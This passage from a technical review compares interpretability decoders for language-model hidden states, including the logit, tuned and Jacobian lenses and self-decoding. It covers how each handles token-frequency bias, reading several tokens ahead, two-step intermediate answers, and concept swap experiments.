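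The logit lens, which has no trained parameters of its own, shows no preference for common words in the same early layers. Most of its top tokens there are outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure on early states. This is probably right, since nearly all of the vocabulary is outside the thousand most common tokens, and most meaningless output would be too. Still, the preference for common words appears only with a decoder that could have learned it in training.

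### The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens's bias

More direct evidence comes from a July 2026 study by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right],\qquad q^{\ell}_{\text{Jac}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^\ell)\big).$$

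The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final state at position $t'$ per small change in one coordinate of the earlier state at position $t$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts, without training the result to match the model's output. According to Barez and colleagues, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a state influences what the model outputs. On the Eiffel prompt, "Paris" would score highly if states like the one at "in" tend, over many texts, to make that word more likely now or later.

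The study compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25 evenly spaced depths, measuring how well each agreed with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, where its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's. The study did not test self-decoding, so we can't tell from these results where it would rank.

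The Jacobian lens's low score is not very surprising, because it mixes effects on the next token with effects on later ones. It also lacks a constant term. A first-order approximation to the final state would have the form

$$h^L\approx \bar h^L+J_\ell\,(h^\ell-\bar h^\ell),$$

where the bars denote averages, and the lens keeps only $J_\ell h^\ell$. Whatever the average final state contributes, including a preference for common tokens, drops out. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor score as acceptable, since they designed the lens to reveal concepts the model is working with.

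Gurnee and colleagues also found why the tuned lens outperforms the logit lens in the first third of the network. The tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity there, and removing its bias reduced the KL divergence between the two lenses' outputs to nearly zero. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage therefore comes from the bias, which is one fixed vector per layer. They conclude that the tuned lens does not use its input at these depths.

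That conclusion is slightly stronger than the measurement supports. When its matrix is the identity, the tuned lens computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^\ell+b_\ell))$, which still includes the state. Belrose and colleagues arrived at this formula as a first step towards the tuned lens. The invented logits below, which leave out normalisation, show how the bias can account for the whole difference between the lenses while the prediction still depends on the input.

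| | Meaningless fragment | "Lincoln" | "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens after "Abraham" | 9 | 7 | 2 | fragment |
| Logit lens after "in" | 9 | 0 | 3 | fragment |
| Added by the bias | −9 | 0 | +3 | |
| Tuned lens after "Abraham" | 0 | 7 | 5 | "Lincoln" |
| Tuned lens after "in" | 0 | 0 | 6 | "the" |

This tuned lens gives different and sensible answers to the two prompts, even though it would be identical to the logit lens without its bias. If the bias added 12 to "the" instead of 3, the answer would be "the" both times. Whether the answer changes with the prompt depends on how large the bias is compared with the variation between states. Swapping in states from unrelated prompts would measure this, but removing the bias does not.

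### What two controls for token frequency can detect

Gupta and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the common words came from the lens. In the first, they averaged the probability of each token over many prompts. The tuned lens's averages at intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B matched those of the final layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This rules out a lens that favours common tokens more than the model does on average, but it can't detect a lens that ignores its input, because the best constant answer is the model's average distribution, $\bar p$, which would match the averages perfectly.

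For the second control, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses and cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" makes up 4–5% of the corpus, so the cut reduced its weight to that of a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. They take this as evidence that the preference for common words is present in the states.

How informative the result is depends on exactly what they cut, and their description fits two procedures. One multiplies the term for "the" in the KL sum by a weight of 0.001. A lens that minimises this loss gives each token a probability proportional to its weight times the model's probability, so where the model gives "the" 40%, the lens should give it less than 0.1%. "The" should then almost never be the top prediction, whether the lens ignores its input or makes full use of it. If "the" remained the top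 prediction, that would show only that training had stopped short of the minimum.

The other procedure skips nearly all training positions where "the" is the answer. At the remaining positions, the model often gives "the" a fair probability as an alternative to "a" or a noun. A constant lens trained on those positions could still rank "the" near the top. So neither version distinguishes a lens whose output depends on the state from one whose output doesn't.

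They also argue that the loss function doesn't explain the lens's preference for common words. Every layer's lens has the same loss function, so a preference caused by the loss should appear at all layers, but common words dominate only the early ones. However, a lens that relies on averages only when the state is uninformative would produce the same pattern.

Other counts in the study are more useful here. A constant lens has a single top token for all prompts. The lens on Pythia-6.9B had several, and about 10% of its early top tokens were outside the thousand commonest, so its output did vary with the input. One could measure the amount of variation with

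$$\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q^\ell_i\,\|\,\bar q^{\,\ell}\big),$$

where $q^\ell_i$ is the lens's distribution for prompt $i$ and $\bar q^{\,\ell}$ is its average. This is zero for a lens that gives every prompt the same answer, however well that answer matches the model on average.

The strongest evidence that a tuned lens does more than guess the same token at every position comes from eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, reports that a tuned lens at layer 1 ranked the model's final prediction first at 28–33% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. The paper's introduction gives a lower tuned-lens figure, about 20%, for two of the 32-billion-parameter models. Even 20% is too high for a constant guess, because a single token would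 have to be the model's top prediction at one position in five across web pages, scientific papers and code.

In those models, the trained lens must be using the state, though it may use little more than the current token, which is often enough to predict "the" after "of". Even that differs from the account of Sonnet 4.5, and it is unclear whether this is because the models differ or because the lenses were trained differently. A training run that is too short or makes only small updates could leave the matrix at its starting point, the identity, even if a better one exists. The lenses for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 were trained for 500 steps, twice as many as the lenses of Belrose and colleagues, and with a different optimiser.

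The benchmark's least-squares lens can also default to an average prediction. Because it has a bias term, it predicts the average final state plus a correction that depends on the input, and an ideal fit would shrink that correction towards zero where the input contains little information about the final state. Its slight lead in the first ten layers could therefore come partly from favouring the most common tokens, and not only from predicting tokens that usually follow the current one.

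### A small test on GPT-2

A small independent test compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. It used 60 prompts and scored each lens by the median rank it gave to the model's own top token. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two lenses nearly tied in the remaining layer. The test computed the Jacobian matrices from only 30 text sequences, but using 150 for the small model barely changed the result.

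This agrees with the ranking on Sonnet 4.5 but is weak support for it, because the larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters and the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family.

The test's more useful finding is that the logit lens achieved its median rank of 43 at the lowest layer, in a vocabulary of 50,257, mostly by favouring common tokens. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens end with the same output step, which adds a different constant to each token's logit. These constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

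One variant of the Jacobian lens, with all but the largest 1% of its matrix entries set to zero, appeared to do better than the logit lens, beating it in 7 of the 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens for the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. Counting distinct top tokens is probably the simplest way to detect a decoder that hardly uses its input, and it would be easy to add to the *Patchscopes* benchmark.

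### How long the current token persists

Early states hold plenty of information, but much of it concerns the token the model has just read. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. They applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and counted how often the current token and the next token in the text appeared among the top five. The current token appeared more often until around layer 17, nearly two-thirds of the way up, and the next token appeared more often after that. In one passage, the state at "musical" decoded to "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21 (the text continued with "chord"). Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar transition at other depths.

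Gemma's design partly explains why the logit lens returns the current token for so many layers. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to embed tokens and to score them at the output. The state at "musical" starts as the vector for "musical", which scores highly against itself, and each layer only adds to it. The logit lens will return the input token until the additions outweigh that starting vector. Information about the next token could build up in other directions well before then without moving that token into the top five.

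*From Tokens to Words* looked for the current word in Llama2-7B's internal states. It split ordinary words into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", fed the pieces to the model, and compared the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. From layer 8 of 32, the closest embedding was often that of the whole word. The match rate peaked at over 80% at layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the state was turning into a prediction of the next token.

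The experimenters used a word-repetition prompt for words that the tokenizer always splits. It worked best with states from layers 5 to 7, from which the model regenerated 64% of the words. In the benchmark, self-decoding predicted the next token poorly from a range of layers that includes these, though the models and prompts differed.

The description "current token" is also slightly too narrow. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into four tokens, the last of which is "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that, at the last token of such words and names, information about the individual tokens disappears in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models seem to replace the fragment with a representation of the whole word or name.

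Some of the noise in early readings comes from the decoder. The post *R-lens* describes a variant of the Jacobian lens that changes how errors accumulate when one computes the derivatives backwards through the layers. In early layers, it gives far fewer meaningless tokens and often shows the current token or something close to it, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth". At the misspelling "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the ordinary Jacobian lens never showed that word at that position. The variant had no advantage on the smallest models tested. Its clearer readings are good evidence that early states contain more than the Jacobian lens reveals, but recovering the correct spelling of the current word does not show that the model has predicted the next one.

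Gupta and colleagues used patching instead of a lens to test what early states contribute. They took the state at the position where Pythia-6.9B was about to answer a sentiment question with the options "positive" and "negative", and patched it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. After a patch in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters. Patches from a transition point onward made it answer "positive" or "negative".

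The tuned lens predicted the transition point well in three of their four models. They defined it as the first layer at which the lens's top tokens were exactly the permitted answers. In the fourth model, Llama3-8B, the lens kept "neutral" among the top tokens for the sentiment questions, although it was not a permitted answer.

Below the transition, the source state did not carry enough information about its own task to override the new prompt, and the remaining layers took the task from that prompt. Self-decoding from a low layer faces the same problem, since the only surrounding text is the identity prompt. But the identity prompt is a list of repeated tokens, which calls for a particular answer less strongly than a multiple-choice question does, so weaker traces of the source text may still affect the output.

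## Tests on later tokens and intermediate answers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can answer "8". A decoder that returned "spider" from a middle layer would probably have found a step the model takes, but Precision@1 would count it as a miss. A decoder's rank in the *Patchscopes* benchmark is therefore not enough to determine how well it shows what the model is computing. Several experiments provide evidence on that question, but only one used the identity prompt.

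### Reading several tokens ahead

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, compared linear maps with patching before the identity prompt existed. They used GPT-J, which was later one of the benchmark's four models, and tried to read several tokens ahead from a single hidden state. From the last position of "Madison Square Garden is located in", for instance, they wanted to recover "York" as well as "New". They tested four methods:

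- a linear map from the state straight to vocabulary scores;
- a linear map from the state to the final-layer state at a later position, followed by the unembedding;
- a fixed prompt, which means patching the state into the last position of one of four generic texts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about";
- a learned prompt, which replaces the generic text with ten trained vectors that don't correspond to words.

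The learned prompt was a separate set of vectors for each layer, trained to minimise the KL divergence between the patched run's prediction and the original run's. The linear maps were trained on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, and the learned prompts on 10,000 of those tokens. If the maps minimise squared error, the idealised formula for overfitting puts their error only about 4% above that of the best map, so a shortage of data hurt them much less than it hurt the benchmark's least-squares lens.

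The test set consisted of 1,000 other tokens. GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly at every training and test position. The table gives each method's best score over all 28 layers.

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth | Surprisal on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% | 4.5 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% | 8.8 |
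| Linear map to a final state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% | 14.1 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 15.3 |

The next-token scores are little help in judging early layers, because next-token accuracy peaks at the last layer. The learned prompt did best on later tokens, but the prompt methods had extra information. To predict "York", Pal and colleagues added "New" after the patched state, and to predict the fourth token they added the three before it. The linear maps had only the original state. This probably explains why the fixed prompt did better on tokens further ahead while the linear maps did worse.

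A simple word-pair model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20.1% of the time on the second token. The fixed prompt's 20.8% is no better, given a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so on this evidence patching into a generic prompt recovered nothing about the second token beyond what the first token suggests. The linear map to a final state beat the word-pair model by 9 points without access to the first token, so the hidden state does hold some information about the second. Part of this may still be word-pair knowledge, since the map can detect from the state that "New" comes next and has learned in training that "York" often follows it.

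The learned prompt scored more than twice as high as the word-pair model, which is harder to explain without information from the patched state. It did best at layer 14, halfway up the model. It was particularly accurate when the source text ended in a lowercase word with a space before it, at 51.9% compared with 26.4% for the better of the two linear maps. But the prompt's ten trained vectors might also improve predictions from "New" alone. Running the learned prompt with "New" but no patched state would measure that, and the word-pair model is only a rough substitute for this test.

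The linear maps had higher precision than the fixed prompt on the second token, but also much higher surprisal. If GPT-J gave its 50,400 tokens equal probability, each would have a surprisal of 10.8. The maps' surprisal of 14 to 15 therefore means that their wrong answers were often tokens to which the model gave almost no probability. The fixed prompt's errors were more plausible, probably because the model was continuing real text that included "New".

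In one example from the paper, later tokens contained relevant information that a decoder limited to one token would have missed. For "Marty McFly from", the learned prompt returned places such as "Australia" and "Boston" in many of the lower layers. From around layer 6, the tokens after the place name began to refer to a film, and by layer 25 the output was "Back to the Future".

### Two decoders on two-step questions

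*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* directly compares the logit lens with the identity prompt. Its tasks have two steps, such as going from a landmark to its country and then to the country's capital. For Taq-i Kisra, a ruined palace, the country is Iraq and the answer is Baghdad. The task prompt gives ten example landmarks, each with the right capital, and never mentions the countries.

Khandelwal and Pavlick focused on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and kept only the inputs for which the model could do each step separately. They measured how visible each answer was by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the decoder ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on. At every layer, they took the highest value over all positions from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. Both decoders return single tokens, so they scored only the first token of each answer.

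The logit lens clearly showed some intermediate answers but not others. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word. But when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any sign of the director. In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer either reached first or second place in some layer or never got into the top ten.

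The identity prompt gave broadly similar results. In the tasks where the logit lens had shown intermediate answers, they again appeared before the final answer or together with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that the two might appear in the same layer because they come from different positions. Self-decoding could also cause this by itself, because the layers after the patch may finish the translation.

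The decoders differed more in a second analysis, which asked why the model shows an intermediate answer in some tasks and not in others. Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model skips the intermediate step when a task corresponds to a simple shift between vectors. For each task, they looked for a single vector $d$ such that

$$w_{\text{answer}}\approx e_x+d,$$

where $e_x$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens and $w_{\text{answer}}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer's first token. They then compared how well this worked with how visible the intermediate answers were. With the logit lens, tasks that fitted the shift well had less visible intermediate answers, and the relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks ($r^2=0.65$). With the identity prompt, it accounted for only 30%.

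They suggest that intermediate answers may be easier to find in the directions the logit lens uses, and the identity prompt is designed to estimate next tokens rather than intermediate answers.

The lower figure is weak evidence that the logit lens is the better decoder. An $r^2$ measures how closely visibility follows the geometry of the embeddings, not how often a decoder finds the right intermediate answer. A decoder that found every intermediate answer would have an $r^2$ of zero, because visibility would not vary. The two measures in the logit-lens analysis are also not fully independent, because both use rows of the unembedding matrix, one to score the shift and the other to look for the intermediate answer. This overlap might strengthen their relationship.

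The sample is also small, since only 12 of the original 18 tasks had enough correct answers to include. If both correlations were computed from these 12, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.89 for the logit lens's $r^2$ and from 0 to 0.73 for the identity prompt's. When Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the shift with a general linear map, the gap narrowed, with 0.52 for the logit lens and 0.34 for the identity prompt. They repeated the logit-lens analysis of the shift on four other models and found values from 0.61 to 0.75, so that relationship seems solid, but they measured the weaker one for self-decoding on only one model.

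A patching experiment offers better support for what the logit lens found. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. They chose states in which the first word's antonym was clearly visible. The insertion lowered the original Spanish answer's score by 0.95 and raised the score of the Spanish word for the first word's antonym by 0.20. Neither run would have given that word by itself, so the inserted state must have supplied the antonym and the receiving run must have translated it into Spanish.

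In two tasks that start from a product and its company, patching had larger effects when the company had appeared in the reading than when it had not. The company's absence from a reading is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that the model reached its answer without using the company.

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, argue that patching misses information when the patched vector is too weak. They tried to interpret an MLP's output at "Wales", apparently in the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". When they patched this output into a prompt for a description, the resulting description was of a car company. When they multiplied the output by a constant before patching it, the description was of a royal title for a woman.

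They found that amplification sometimes helps with whole hidden states as well. They didn't use the identity prompt, but we can work out what a very large multiplier $\alpha$ would do there. All the benchmark's models normalise a state before each attention or MLP step, so multiplying the state doesn't make the later updates $\tilde u_k$ grow in proportion. As $\alpha$ increases,

$$\mathrm{norm}\Big(\alpha h^\ell+\sum_{k>\ell}\tilde u_k\Big)\;\to\;\mathrm{norm}(h^\ell).$$

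Self-decoding then becomes the logit lens. Intermediate multipliers would give decoders between the two, which complete less of the computation than ordinary self-decoding. These decoders might be useful for finding intermediate answers, and they would need no training.

### Three lenses on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested lenses more directly, with six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The sets covered multi-step facts, associations, translation between languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often the concept was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

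The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, although it had been the worst of the three at matching the next-token distribution. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens, the best next-token predictor, came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens trained to predict the next token should return.

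In one multi-step example, the intermediate concept is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward, and "Mars" appeared in some layers only at a lower rank.

This follows from the tuned lens's training. Suppose the model's final distribution gives "red" a probability of almost 1. A lens that splits its probability equally between "Mars" and "red" has a KL divergence of 0.69, and a lens that gives it all to "red" has a divergence near zero. Training therefore removes "Mars" from the lens's output wherever the lens can predict "red" from the state. As the lens gets better at this, it shows less of how the model reached the answer.

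A decoder that gives "red" also scores better on precision@1 and surprisal than one that gives "Mars". Self-decoding has no training that would suppress "Mars", but its later layers may carry out the step from "Mars" to "red". We don't know how often this happens, because Gurnee and colleagues did not include self-decoding in their comparison. They mention methods that patch a state into another prompt only as alternatives that are more expressive but take more compute and are more likely to produce output with no basis in the state.

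The Jacobian lens also doesn't always outperform the logit lens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for intermediate values in DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, as it added two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The values were clearest at the same layer and position with both lenses, and the lenses' accuracies were within 2 points of each other.

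### Removing and swapping concepts

Finding "spider" in a state doesn't prove that the model uses it to reach "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the states and observed the effect on the output. For a lens with matrix $M_\ell$, a token's direction is its row of $W_U M_\ell$. In the ablation test, they removed the hidden state's component along the direction for the intermediate concept. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction.

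In the swap test, they exchanged one concept for another. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the new state is

$$h'=h+V(\sigma(c)-c),\qquad c=V^{+}h,$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, and $\sigma$ exchanges these two numbers. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8". On 50 two-step questions, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the other two lenses worked substantially less often on all three models.

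The ablation result partly follows from the method, since the Jacobian lens picks out directions by their effect on the output. The swap result is more convincing, because replacing "spider" with "ant" has to produce "6", not "ant". However, the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

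Swaps failed often enough that a lens direction can't be the whole representation of a concept. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap.

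These tests don't work in the same form for self-decoding, because it has no fixed direction for each token. One could instead use the gradient of its "spider" score with respect to the patched state, but this gradient changes from state to state. It would be simpler to choose states by self-decoding and then patch them as Khandelwal and Pavlick did. If self-decoding produced "spider" from a state, and moving that state to a question about another animal made the model answer "8", the reading would have some causal support.

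### Decoding through the model's own last blocks

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how much a reading can depend on which layers process the state. They examined Huginn-3.5B, which has two opening blocks, a loop of four blocks, and two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 repetitions of the loop, a state passes through 68 blocks.

Lu and colleagues decoded states from inside the loop with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which sends a state directly through the two closing blocks and then the unembedding. Like self-decoding, the coda lens uses part of the model as the decoder, but it has no separate target prompt and skips the remaining repetitions.

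Researchers used 100 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and checked how many of each lens's top five tokens could begin a number. For states from the loop's fourth block, nearly all of the coda lens's tokens could, and almost none of the logit lens's could. For one state, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "1". For states from the first two blocks, the logit lens returned many numbers, and the coda lens instead returned words such as "answer" and "clarification".

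The coda converts states from the fourth block correctly, but in normal use it never receives states from the other blocks, which probably explains much of the result. Running extra layers can therefore make a reading worse when they receive a state from the wrong point in the network. Self-decoding avoids this mismatch by putting the state back at the layer it came from, although the context is still unfamiliar. The logit lens's failure on the fourth block shows that states can contain numerical information that the unembedding alone cannot recover.

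Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn works in steps. They selected 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. For each decoder, they used the block where it worked best. If the model first multiplied and then added, 6 should have risen in the rankings before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and 7 mostly ranked higher than 6, apart from a brief reversal around the sixth repetition. A decoding error is less likely because two very different decoders agree. However, Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of questions correctly, so it may not have learned to do this arithmetic in steps.
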